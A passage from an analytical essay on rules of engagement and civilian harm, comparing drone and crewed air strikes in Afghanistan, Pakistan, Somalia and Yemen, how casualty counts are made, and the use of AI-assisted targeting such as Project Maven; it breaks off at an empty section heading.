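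A commander might have other grounds for using force. An enemy fighter who shoots at a robot is a lawful target anyway, so the commander needs no exception to attack a fighter who is alone in a field. Soldiers may also depend on the machine. If a drone is watching for ambushes ahead of a patrol, shooting it down puts the patrol in danger.

The difficult case is someone whose intentions are unclear, such as a man who walks up to a parked robot at night. A human sentry might reasonably fear for his life, but with a robot the army risks only the price of the machine. Suppose the robot costs $100,000, nine out of ten such men are fighters who would destroy it, and the tenth is a civilian. Shooting all ten saves nine robots, worth $900,000, and kills one civilian. American transport officials valued a life at $5.8 million, far more than the robots are worth. Killing nine fighters is also a military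 gain, but the army could get most of that gain by waiting to see what each man does. Rules that allow force to protect "our forces", without saying whether that includes equipment, leave the robot's operator to decide whether to shoot.

### The 2009 directive and soldiers' lives

International forces killed 828 Afghan civilians in 2008, 39% of all civilian deaths in the war that year. Directives in 2007 and 2008 had not stopped the worst incidents, and in May 2009 air strikes during a battle in Farah province killed many more civilians. McChrystal took over the NATO-led force, known as ISAF, in June and issued his directive on 2 July. It allowed air strikes and artillery fire on residential compounds only under a few conditions, which the military did not publish. In an example from *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009), if Taliban fighters took cover in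 a home, troops could break off the fight and wait for them to come out instead of calling in aircraft.

McChrystal accepted that restraint "entails risks to our troops". But he argued that turning the population against them would be much more dangerous.

Civilians did become safer from ISAF. Felter and Shapiro calculate that its forces killed or wounded about 0.04 civilians per combat incident before the directive and 0.02 afterwards. The rate began to fall in late May, several weeks before the directive came out, so the directive cannot account for all of the decline. Pressure from commanders after the Farah strikes probably contributed.

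Critics said that soldiers died because of this. One told The Washington Times (2013) it was no coincidence that American casualties had more than doubled between January 2009 and August 2010. But President Obama sent many more troops in that period. Kolenda (2016), in *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, attributes the rise to newly arrived units fighting their way into Taliban strongholds. He reports that troops' death rate in ground fighting, adjusted for force size, was 7% lower in 2012 than in 2006. Between 2010 and 2012 it fell by 22%, while the number of civilians killed by international forces fell by 41%.

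Kolenda helped to design the reforms, and his comparisons do not isolate the directive's effect. The first leaves out the years when casualties rose, and the second starts in the year Petraeus revised the rules. JCOA also found no apparent increase in friendly casualties, but its paper does not give the figures. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that the doubling proves the rules were deadly, but not to rule out a smaller harm to troops, especially in the first year.

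Some soldiers almost certainly faced more danger, like the Rangers whose superiors refused their request for a missile. A British sergeant in Helmand complained that his men were not allowed to shoot back when people shot at them. Petraeus found that some officers had been adding their own restrictions to McChrystal's, and he forbade it, so part of the problem was how the chain of command had applied the directive. According to Felter and Shapiro, Petraeus's version made protecting Afghan civilians and protecting soldiers equal moral imperatives, which is close to Luban's minimum standard.

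Restraint can also protect soldiers. In January 2010 a crowd in Helmand, angered by a false rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran, threw rocks and bricks at a unit of Marines and injured several. The Marines did not respond with more force, although the rules allowed it. In the following months, the unit was among the most successful in the country at finding buried bombs, largely because local people told the Marines where the bombs were.

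Felter, Shapiro and their colleagues found the same pattern in data from Iraq. After a typical incident in which the coalition harmed civilians, insurgents carried out about two more attacks in the district over the next two weeks, and people in the province phoned in 1.6 fewer tips over the next week. In Afghanistan, an ISAF study found that attacks stayed higher for 14 weeks. Time's *McChrystal's Rules Helped Reduce Attacks, Study Says* reported a similar conclusion from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Felter was not neutral, since he had led the ISAF team that explained McChrystal's policy to the troops. But the Iraqi data came from a different war and mostly from before the policy existed.

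If these findings are right, bombing a house may save a platoon today and lead to the deaths of other soldiers next month. Heavy firepower would then be worse for both soldiers and civilians in the long run. That would also explain why a platoon and its general can disagree in good faith, since the soldiers who hold their fire are rarely the ones who benefit.

But this argument for restraint depends on having soldiers in the villages. An army that fights only with drones has no patrols for angry neighbours to attack, and it needs fewer tips about buried bombs. McChrystal told Felter that the troops who best understood the need to protect civilians were those who had spent a long time among them, which drone crews never do. Taking soldiers out of danger therefore removes a reason for strict rules as well as a reason for loose ones.

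Strict rules can also harm civilians. ISAF's restraint protected the Taliban too, and Felter and Shapiro think this probably contributed to the rise in civilian deaths in the directive's first year, since insurgents caused most of them. In February 2013, after an air strike killed ten civilians, President Karzai banned Afghan forces from requesting air support in residential areas. As those forces took over the fighting that year, they harmed more and more civilians with mortars and artillery. Kolenda attributes this partly to the loss of ISAF's more precise weapons. He does not blame Karzai's ban, but a rule against one weapon does not protect civilians if soldiers replace it with a less accurate one.

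### Rules that loosen during a battle

A government may write strict rules and then relax them during the fighting. Levy gives two examples. In April 2004 American-led forces tried to take the Iraqi city of Fallujah, but stopped after three weeks, largely because of criticism over civilian deaths. When they tried again in November, they planned a slower operation under rules that forbade striking any non-combatant except in self-defence. More civilians died than in the first battle, and much of the city was destroyed. Israel also began its 2014 operation in Gaza more cautiously after a UN inquiry had condemned its conduct in 2008–09, but it killed more civilians than it had in the earlier operation. Levy writes that the rules were "gradually loosening" during both operations.

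The higher death tolls do not prove this on their own. The first battle of Fallujah ended early, while in the second the attackers took the city, which would probably have led to more deaths under any rules. In Gaza, the army had new orders to destroy tunnels under crowded districts. Levy's more general explanation is that armies reconsider whom to put at risk when they run into obstacles, especially unforeseen ones. A commander who has promised to take a district by Friday and is losing soldiers there has a strong reason to interpret "self-defence" more broadly.

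Both armies had troops in the streets, so they may have loosened their rules to protect them. An army that sent machines instead would not have that motive, but it would still face the deadline. If software proposes the targets, the army may only need to lower the required level of certainty to loosen the rules for every strike at once.

### Near certainty in Somalia

Under Obama, American rules for strikes in Somalia required near certainty that no civilian would be killed or injured. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who commanded American special operations forces in Africa from 2015 to 2017, said analysts had to confirm a target with informants, video, intercepted communications and other intelligence from several platforms, according to The War Horse. In 2016 the administration began to allow strikes that protected American and African troops fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group,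 even if the target posed no immediate threat to an American. It kept the requirements to identify the target and spare bystanders.

In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of the country an "area of active hostilities". As The Intercept reported, this lifted the near-certainty rule there. Fewer agencies had to vet each strike, and Bolduc said it became enough to have a reasonable probability that the target was present. The number of strikes rose from 19 in 2016 to at least 38 in 2017.

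Bolduc also told Amnesty International how the definition of a target had changed. In The Intercept's *U.S. Airstrikes Are Killing Civilians in Somalia*, he lists four criteria: age, sex, being in an area thought to support al-Shabaab, and being close to its members. The American military's Africa Command, Africom, said this was inaccurate but would not say what the criteria were. Amnesty investigated five attacks from 2017 and 2018 and found credible evidence that they had killed 14 civilians. In one, three men had irrigated fields until late at night and then lay down under a tree to sleep, and a strike killed them about an hour later. Eighteen people told Amnesty that the men did not belong to al-Shabaab, but Africom maintained that they did and that they had not been asleep.

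An internal Africom document lends some support to Bolduc's account. It describes an August 2018 strike on a vehicle carrying four men, all of whom Africom had publicly called terrorists. According to the document, only two of them seemed to be armed, and "circumstantial factors" linked three to al-Shabaab. A command that required near certainty about each person would have had difficulty explaining why it called the fourth man a terrorist, though the document does not show what the crew believed before it fired.

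Africom argued for more strikes on the grounds that they saved lives. General Stephen Townsend, whom Trump had nominated to lead it, told the Senate in 2019 that strikes had put pressure on the network behind car bombs in Mogadishu, and that such attacks had fallen by a third in 2018. If the strikes caused that fall, they may have saved more civilians than they killed. But the benefit did not last, or the strikes did not weaken al-Shabaab as a whole. In early 2020, a Pentagon inspector general described the group as a growing threat despite the continued strikes.

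### Air power in Afghanistan after 2017

Trump also expanded the military's freedom to strike in Afghanistan. Until then, American aircraft could attack Taliban fighters only if the fighters were near Afghan troops or their American advisers. In October 2017 the defence secretary, James Mattis, told the Senate that he had removed this proximity requirement because it had kept the military from using its air power fully. Military Times' *Mattis reveals new rules of engagement* (2017) reports that he was also sending advisers to lower-level Afghan units, closer to the fighting.

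The old rule had allowed strikes only on enemies near friendly troops, so the change made a difference mainly where troops were in less danger. A Taliban group resting in a village far from any soldier could now be struck, which put its neighbours at new risk. The change could still be defended as protection for Afghan soldiers whom the group might attack a week later, but the same argument would justify striking nearly any enemy fighter, because nearly all of them may attack someone eventually.

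Mattis said that coalition operations had recently caused fewer civilian casualties, according to the Department of Defense. He spoke too soon after the change for the reported decline to show its effect.

### Jamaame

President Biden's administration required White House approval for drone strikes in Somalia. In February 2025, Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a directive that let Africom's generals approve strikes without it. The Guardian (2026) described the change in its investigation of a strike nine months after the directive. By then, the campaign had grown far beyond its earlier peak.

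On the morning of 15 November 2025, drones circled over Jamaame, a farming town in southern Somalia, and explosions began shortly after nine. Witnesses counted at least 15. The Guardian concluded from photographs, video, X-rays and interviews with witnesses that American missiles had killed at least 12 civilians, including eight children. One mother said her three children ran outside after a blast shook the house, and that another missile hit while they were in the street. About half an hour after the first explosions, two missiles struck a Koranic school where a pregnant woman had taken shelter. She died, but the two-year-old tied to her back survived.

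The day after the attack, Africom said it had been acting against al-Shabaab. It has not said whom it was targeting, and it refused to tell the Guardian whether it had assessed the casualties. The group broadly controls the surrounding area, but every witness said it had no presence in the town. People who live under an armed group may not feel free to say it is present, though this would not explain the dead children. Somali ground forces supported the operation, so the drones may have been protecting troops nearby, but Africom did not say they were.

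The Guardian did not establish who approved the attack or on what evidence, so the new directive may not have caused these deaths. Jethro Norman, a researcher at the Danish Institute for International Studies, told the newspaper that Somalis sometimes give the Americans false information to get rid of rivals. Officials in Washington might have believed such a lie too, but they might also have asked how long the drones had been watching and who lived in the houses.

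Even with approval from Washington, the length of the attack would have been a problem. Velicovich said that drone cameras are sharp enough to read a licence plate and that operators can tell children from adults. If the crews saw children in the street after the first explosions, they had a reason to stop, and pausing would not have put the crews in danger. The Pentagon would not say why the firing continued.

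### Whether soldiers' safety explains loose rules

If armies loosened their rules mainly to protect their own soldiers, the rules should tighten once the soldiers are out of danger. Some rules work this way. Petraeus's two exceptions applied only when troops were at risk, and in 2016 the Obama administration widened its authority in Somalia to protect troops on the ground.

The later changes in Somalia do not fit this explanation, because they followed elections more closely than danger to soldiers. A drone's crew was just as safe under Obama, Trump and Biden, but the rules loosened in 2017, tightened under Biden and loosened again in 2025. American commandos accompanied Somali forces, and some died, but neither Trump administration limited its looser rules to strikes that protected them.

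Armies have also tightened their rules while their soldiers were in great danger. ISAF did so in 2009, just as it was sending more troops into Taliban strongholds. It accepted the risk because it believed it would lose the war without the population's support. *Minimizing civilian harm in populated areas* (2017) reports that the African Union's force in Somalia also tightened its rules, limiting its use of artillery and mortars near civilians. That force was fighting on the ground against an enemy that may have killed as many as 141 Kenyan soldiers in one attack on a base in January 2016.

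The motives for loosening the rules differed. Mattis wanted to make full use of air power, and Townsend wanted to keep up the pressure on al-Shabaab's leaders. Ryan reports in *Pete Hegseth's Hostility to Battlefield Restraint* that Hegseth had long complained of "weak" and "woke" policies that he thought stood in the way of victory. Before Trump returned to office, his advisers asked officials to review, and possibly close, a Pentagon centre set up to help the military avoid harming civilians. Norman suspects that by insulting Somalis, Trump also tells commanders that Somali lives don't matter. The White House dismissed this accusation with ridicule. The Guardian found no evidence that the insults influenced any particular strike.

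A government that wanted civilians to benefit from its soldiers' safety could write rules under which an order to strike under uncertainty is lawful only while identifiable people are in danger. The proximity requirement in Afghanistan was close to such a rule, but a new administration dropped it because it wanted more strikes.

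## Evidence from remotely piloted aircraft, and how civilian deaths are counted

By late 2025 the American military had confirmed killing five civilians in Somalia since its first strikes there in 2007. The monitoring group Airwars put the number at between 91 and 167. Any claim about whether civilians became safer when aircraft were piloted remotely depends on figures like these and how they were collected.

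### How Airwars and the Pentagon count

Airwars relies on reports from people near a strike. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers search local-language news and social media every day, archive what they find and grade each alleged incident. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* grades 99 incidents this way.

| Grade | Meaning | Incidents | Civilian deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed or fair | The attacker accepts responsibility, or two or more credible sources report the harm and a strike probably took place nearby | 37 | 91–167 |
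| Weak | Only one source reports it | 25 | 89–98 |
| Contested | Sources disagree about who was responsible | 23 | 53–122 |
| Discounted | The dead were fighters, or someone else was probably responsible | 14 | 11–20 |

Only the top row counts towards the estimate, so Airwars leaves out many deaths that may well have happened. It may also include some that did not happen, since two local sources can repeat the same rumour and Airwars often cannot check further. The grading criteria also vary slightly between wars. In Gaza, where local sources rarely bother to name Israel as the attacker, Airwars grades a credible incident as fair if one source names Israel.

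The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, starts from its own records when it assesses a report of civilian harm, according to its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*. Staff first try to match the report to an American operation, and if they can't, they may drop the case. Otherwise, a unit that took no part in the strike reviews the available video, intelligence, news and testimony, and decides whether the strike "more likely than not" harmed civilians.

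That threshold is modest, and the Pentagon has planning records and secret intelligence that Airwars never sees. But Pentagon investigators have rarely visited the site. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* cites a study of 228 American investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators inspected the site in 16% of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5%. Africom evaluated 37 reports from Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 and interviewed no civilian witnesses. Its spokesman said it could not get into al-Shabaab's strongholds and had other ways of assessing the reports.

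Many reports never reached a full assessment. The American-led coalition against ISIS first checked each report against a list of yes/no questions, and classed it as "non-credible" if any answer was "no". Airwars followed up 70 cases and reported in Responsible Statecraft (2022) that the coalition had gone beyond this list in only seven.

### Why official counts run low

A soldier who mistakes a civilian for a fighter will usually record the death as a fighter's. Lewis and Vavrichek (2016), in *Rethinking the Drone War*, cite an American air strike in Deh Bala, in eastern Afghanistan, in July 2008. A military spokesman said it had harmed only combatants. Local people then found and identified the bodies, which belonged to a group walking to a wedding, and an American inquiry confirmed dozens of civilian casualties.

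Official counts of civilian deaths can take years to correct. After a strike near El Burr in Somalia on 1 April 2018, Africom announced that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians. A year later it admitted that two of the dead were a woman and a child. It did not accept a third civilian death, that of a teenage boy, until 2025, after civil society organisations had sent in new information and Africom had re-examined the video and interviewed more people. *U.S. Africa Command Quarterly Civilian Harm Assessment Report* (2025) describes this death as "previously unknown to the command".

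In Afghanistan, after several such embarrassments, American forces began sending ground troops to inspect the damage when they could. Lewis, who wrote the part of the book on Pakistan, found that these troops were far less likely to miss civilian deaths than people assessing the damage from the air. An army that keeps its soldiers out of a country to protect them can't make these inspections, so it loses some of the people most likely to discover a mistake. Official records may therefore show the fewest civilian deaths in the places where the military knows least about the damage.

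This helps to explain some implausible official claims about drones. In June 2011 John Brennan, then the White House's counterterrorism adviser, said that American drones had not caused "a single collateral death" in a year. Lawfare noted that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British organisation that tracked the strikes, counted at least 84 civilian casualties in 2010 and 52 in 2011. According to press reports that Lewis cites, American officials counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence later proved otherwise. If so, they reversed the legal presumption that a person of doubtful status is a civilian.

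Independent counts also depend on such choices. For drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2013, the New America Foundation, a think tank, recorded at least 258 civilian deaths and another 198 deaths of people whose status was unknown. Lewis counts the unknowns as civilians, which raises the minimum to 456. He also warns that press reports tend to exaggerate the death toll of the most prominent incidents.

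### What the Pentagon accepted in Yemen

Between March and May 2025 the United States bombed the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. It did not at first acknowledge killing civilians, but in August 2026 the Pentagon told Congress that three attacks had killed 153 and injured 243. The attacks killed 80 at the port of Ras Isa, 68 at a migrant detention centre in Saada and five in the capital, Sanaa. The text of the Pentagon's report swaps the numbers of dead and injured at Saada, but its total of 153 deaths fits the higher figure of 68.

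Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that Airwars had referred all three incidents to the military. Non-governmental organisations had also referred another 15 incidents that were still under assessment. The Pentagon might have learned of an attack as large as Ras Isa anyway, but the outside reports gave it specific cases to respond to. Its investigators visited none of the three sites and interviewed no witnesses, because the Houthis held the area. Even so, their figures were close to those of Airwars, which had counted at least 84 dead at the port and three or four in Sanaa.

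Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths over the whole campaign. Costs of War's *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) reports that Mwatana, a Yemeni human rights organisation, counted 208 deaths after its staff visited several of the sites and conducted 59 interviews. The two groups used different methods, so their similar totals are a good reason to trust both.

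The official figure for Yemen is much closer to the independent figures than official figures were in earlier campaigns. The Iraq and Syria figures below come from The Cipher Brief.

| Campaign | Official civilian deaths | Airwars' count | Airwars' count ÷ official |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Somalia, 2007 to late 2025 | 5 | 91–167 | 18–33 |
| Iraq and Syria, 2014 to January 2019 | 1,190 | at least 7,200 | at least 6 |
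| Yemen, March to May 2025 | 153 | at least 224 | about 1.5 |

Two very large attacks account for nearly all the deaths the Pentagon accepted in Yemen, so its accepting them does not necessarily mean it has become more candid. Airwars counts about 70 more deaths than the Pentagon does, spread across some 27 smaller incidents, an average of two or three in each. Most incidents in Somalia are also small, and one death in a remote farming village is easier to overlook than 80 at a port.

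The undercount varies so much that nobody can correct official figures by multiplying them by a standard amount. This variation also makes the figures unreliable for comparing aircraft. If the military misses a third of the deaths in one campaign and 95% in another, the second may look safer even if it was several times deadlier.

Africom has made its strikes harder to assess. Until April 2025, its press releases normally estimated how many people a strike had killed and whether any were civilians. A release dated 12 April still did so, according to *AFRICOM Says It Won’t Share Info on Casualties in Somalia Strikes*, but later ones did not. Africom cited "operational security" (Capital FM, 2025). It kept publishing quarterly reports on civilian harm for at least a few more months, but these cover only allegations it receives. Africom also no longer gives the location in some strike announcements,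 according to Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026). Missing locations affect independent counts too, because Airwars can grade an unacknowledged incident as "fair" only if a strike probably happened nearby.

### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

Lewis's study for JCOA of classified records from Afghanistan is the best-matched comparison of drones with crewed aircraft, because both flew in the same war, in the same year and after the same effort to reduce civilian deaths from the air. Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013) gives the study's period as mid-2010 to mid-2011.

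Lewis found that drone strikes were about ten times more likely than strikes by crewed aircraft to harm civilians, but that the harmful strikes of each kind caused about the same number of casualties on average. Geographical Imaginations' *That others may die* quotes both findings. As an invented example, if crewed aircraft harmed civilians in one strike out of 100, drones did so in ten out of 100, and each harmful strike hurt roughly the same number of people. Since the typical harmful drone strike was no worse, the drones' weapons were probably not the problem. Drone crews seem to have attacked the wrong people, or attacked with civilians nearby, more often.

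Lewis argued that the outcome depends on the whole process of attacking, including planning and training. He did not conclude that drones are inherently more dangerous. *Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, from CNA, the research organisation where he later worked on the subject, attributes the extra risk to a failure to address factors other than the aircraft. In one of his examples, from 2010, a Predator drone's crew was watching two vehicles in Uruzgan province and misread the occupants' behaviour as preparation for an attack on American special forces. When another vehicle joined them, the crew assumed that it was hostile too. All three carried civilians, and the attack caused dozens of casualties. A helicopter fired the missiles, so a table sorted by aircraft would list these casualties under crewed aircraft, even though the drone's crew made the mistake.

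The study's main weakness is that only a summary is public, so outsiders cannot check whether the drones' missions explain much of the difference. They might if commanders mostly used drones to hunt men in villages and crewed aircraft to bomb fighters on hillsides. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Bureau study reveals vacuum of information around Afghanistan drone strikes* (2014) found that almost nothing was known about where drones had struck in Afghanistan or whom they had killed.

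If differences between the missions don't explain why drone attacks were more dangerous for Afghan civilians than attacks by crewed aircraft, then the switch to drones increased the danger of each attack. That would be displaced risk but not risk transfer, because the mistakes that harmed civilians didn't make pilots any safer.

### Zenko and Wolf's thirty-five times

In 2016 Micah Zenko and Amelia Wolf, of the Council on Foreign Relations, calculated that drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia killed 35 times as many civilians as crewed air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. Their summary, *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?*, rounds this to "roughly thirty". They suspected that the missiles were accurate but that the crews had misidentified the people they hit.

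Barela and Plaw (2016), in *The Precision of Drones*, found serious faults in Zenko and Wolf's calculation. Zenko and Wolf counted one civilian death for every 72 bombs or missiles in Iraq and Syria, and one for every 1.6 drone strikes elsewhere, a 45-fold difference. This compared individual weapons with whole strikes, which in Iraq and Syria used about 3.4 weapons on average. Zenko and Wolf also averaged Airwars' count of 1,118 deaths with the Pentagon's 35, which nearly halved the death toll for crewed aircraft, but made no such adjustment for drones. Correcting both problems reduces the difference to about sevenfold.

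The choice of period explains the rest. The drone figures covered 2009 to 2015, while the mostly crewed campaign in Iraq and Syria began only in August 2014. Barela and Plaw counted both from 2014 to June 2016 and found 0.067 civilian deaths per strike in the campaigns fought mostly with drones, against 0.099 in Iraq and Syria. On this count, the crewed campaign looked about 50% deadlier for civilians per strike. This result is also fragile, because the drone figure represents fewer than nine deaths in 130 strikes, and five more deaths would have reversed the comparison.

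Estimates based on official data were no more stable. In July 2016 the Obama administration acknowledged between 64 and 116 civilian deaths from 473 strikes outside war zones since 2009. Compared with the Pentagon's count for Iraq and Syria, drones appeared 59 times deadlier to civilians per strike. By November the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, Versus Drone Strikes* (2016) reported 0.19 civilian deaths per drone strike, about 21 times the 0.009 per strike in Iraq and Syria, where most strikes were by crewed aircraft. The ratio fell because the civilian deaths the Pentagon acknowledged in Iraq and Syria had grown faster than the number of strikes there, while the drone figure had not changed.

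### The freedom to wait

The case for drones is that their pilots have time to avoid harming civilians. Small Wars Journal's *RPA Ethics* argues that pilots can watch until civilians have left the area, and can steer a missile away if someone walks back in. Barela and Plaw give the example of the drone strike that killed Mullah Mansour, the leader of the Afghan Taliban, in May 2016. The operators reportedly followed him from the Iranian border and fired when his car was alone on a highway. Barela and Plaw concede that this argument has always relied more on intuition than on statistics.

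The best data in favour of drones compare later drone strikes with earlier ones. Lewis, analysing the Bureau's data, found that 64% of strikes in Pakistan before 2008 killed civilians, falling to 34% in 2008–09 and about 13% from 2010 to 2013. Barela and Plaw found a similar trend for Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia together, from 1.7 civilian deaths per strike in 2009 to 0.05 in 2015, though the rate rose at times. Poor access for reporters probably hid some deaths, but access was poor throughout, so it is unlikely to explain such a steep fall.

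The crews were no safer in 2015 than in 2009, and through much of this period they kept firing the Hellfire, a missile originally designed to destroy tanks, so the improvement came mostly from something other than safer crews or a different missile. Barela and Plaw credit tighter rules and better targeting, although the Obama administration's near-certainty standard never applied to parts of Pakistan. Lewis thought there was still room to improve, because strikes in Pakistan harmed civilians more often than comparable operations in Afghanistan did.

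For a time, civilian deaths fell even as the campaign grew. Between 2009 and 2010, the number of strikes rose from about 55 to 117, while the minimum count of civilian deaths fell from 94 to 42. The 2009 death count may include up to 41 people killed by cruise missiles fired from a ship at a target in Yemen, but deaths still fell if they are excluded. The government took more care in its attacks, which more than offset the increase in their number.

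These figures show that remote crews can become much more careful, and they fit the argument that waiting helps. They do not show that drones are safer for civilians than crewed aircraft, whose crews may have learned from the same mistakes. Watching also doesn't help much if the observers have already decided what they are looking at, as happened in Uruzgan and Kabul.

### Why the comparisons don't settle it

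Drones and crewed aircraft have mostly done different jobs. In Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, drone crews looked for individuals living among civilians. In Iraq and Syria, crewed aircraft often supported troops against an enemy who held territory and massed for battle. A pilot bombing a trench may kill fewer civilians than a drone crew striking a house, however careful each is. The rules, weapons and training also differed, and changed over time.

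The campaigns are also imperfect evidence about drones. Drones carried out about 95% of the strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, but some of the deadliest attacks there involved crewed aircraft or missiles fired from ships. Official reports rarely separate drone strikes from the others. For the three attacks in Yemen in 2025, the Pentagon lists the type of operation only as "Air", so those entries can't be used to tell whether removing the crew made a difference.

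A single attack can determine whether drones or crewed aircraft have the lower rate of civilian deaths per strike, even when the platform is known. According to the Bureau's data, drones carried out 91 of the 135 American strikes it recorded in Afghanistan in 2015 and killed 14 of the 60 or more civilians who died. Barela and Plaw use this as evidence in favor of drones. But a crewed AC-130 gunship killed 42 people in one attack on a hospital in Kunduz that October. Without that attack, crewed aircraft killed about four civilians in 43 strikes, a lower rate than the drones'. Kunduz should be counted, but a ranking that depends on one attack is a poor guide to which aircraft would kill fewer civilians in another war.

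A fair test would compare attacks by crewed and remotely piloted aircraft on similar targets under the same rules. It would also record how long the crew watched the target and whether anyone checked the result on the ground. The military has much of this information. Until it releases more, Lewis's finding is a serious warning that removing the crew from the aircraft can leave civilians worse off. The record in Pakistan is good evidence that civilians are not always worse off when the crew is removed.

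Even a perfect comparison of civilian deaths per strike would miss any growth in the number of strikes. The United States carried out 63 air strikes in Somalia in 2019, a record at the time, and at least 124 in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

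## Evidence from AI-assisted targeting in Somalia, Gaza and Iran

To strike more often, an army needs more targets as well as more aircraft. For most of the drone wars, people found targets by watching video and studying other intelligence. The American military began using software for part of this work in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars recorded more than twice as many strikes there in the next two years as in the previous two. Israel has since used such software on a far larger scale in Gaza, and so has the United States in Iran.

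### What Project Maven does

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project, describes the demonstration that impressed officials. A startup charged $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared.

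The technique is called computer vision. Developers train a model on footage until it can recognise certain kinds of object, such as people and vehicles. They then run it on live video, where it marks each one it detects, and an analyst decides whether the mark is right. At this stage the software indicates that an object is probably a person, but not whether that person is a fighter.

The project later expanded to cover more of the steps in an attack. From 2018 the company Palantir developed a platform, now called the Maven Smart System, that shows these detections and other intelligence on one screen. In 2022 an American army corps used it to pass Ukraine as many as 267 possible targets in a day.

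*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the AI targeting system used in this year's campaign. The system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a picture of the battlefield. It could list possible targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. Once an officer had chosen a target, the system identified the unit best placed to attack it and suggested a direction of attack and a munition. After the attack, it used damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. Much of the listing and ranking depended on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Pentagon has since barred the company, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

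Officers are supposed to review every target before a strike. One officer told Manson that he had agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) puts the accuracy of the first models in new terrain below 30%, and at times below 10%. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's overall accuracy at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Such a tool can still be useful, because it can run without rest and a person can dismiss its mistakes. But an officer can save time by skipping that check, and the harm from a mistake then falls on whoever is at the marked location.

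### Somalia before and after December 2017

In November 2026 Airwars published Shabibi's *Maven's dawn*, which The Intercept also ran as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. It compares Airwars' records for the two years before Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia with those for the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
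| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

There were 54 more deaths in the second period. At the old rate, the 89 extra strikes would have killed about 35 people, so the growth of the campaign accounts for roughly two thirds of the increase. The remaining 19 or so deaths come from the higher rate per strike. (Even this split flatters the growth in strikes slightly less than it might. If the number of strikes had stayed at 64, the higher rate would have added only about 8 deaths. The other 11 needed both changes at once.)

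The harmful strikes became more common but not deadlier. In both periods they killed between two and three civilians each on average, similar to what Lewis found when he compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be chance, because samples of 64 and 153 strikes would quite often show a gap this wide even if the underlying rate had stayed the same. The growth in the number of strikes is much too large to dismiss as chance.

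Neither part of the increase can be attributed to AI. President Trump had loosened the rules for Somalia nine months before Maven arrived, and strikes were already increasing. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. The first nine months under the new rules fall in the "before" period, so the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of those rules either.

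It is also unclear how much the troops in Somalia used Maven. Kraus writes that special operators there found the software useless at first and disconnected it. Later, with a contractor's help, they found that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles, although more than half of its detections were still wrong. Because Maven was disconnected for part of the period, it is unlikely to explain most of a change this large.

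The best test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it and may not always know. In February 2024 American forces attacked 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after an attack in Jordan killed three American soldiers. CENTCOM's chief technology officer later said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. One missile, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing beside a car. The military accepted that it had killed him. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) reports that when journalists asked about AI, CENTCOM replied that it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85.

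Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Palantir replied that its technology was critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The technology may well have protected some civilians, and Airwars' death counts wouldn't show it if a detection led a crew to call off a strike. But Palantir's claim is a general one and doesn't explain why deaths per strike rose.

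The drone crews were already safe before Maven and stayed safe, so they did not become any safer while Somali civilians became less safe. Only troops on the ground could have become safer, and Airwars' figures do not cover them.

A similar comparison for recent years would be even harder because Africom no longer publishes estimates of casualties. It now has a much better version of Maven than the one its troops unplugged. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) cites figures from the think tank New America showing that the 124 strikes of 2025 exceeded the combined total under Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, also by DeCamp, reports that the 2026 count had reached at least 104 by 1 December.

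### The vehicle at Barisha

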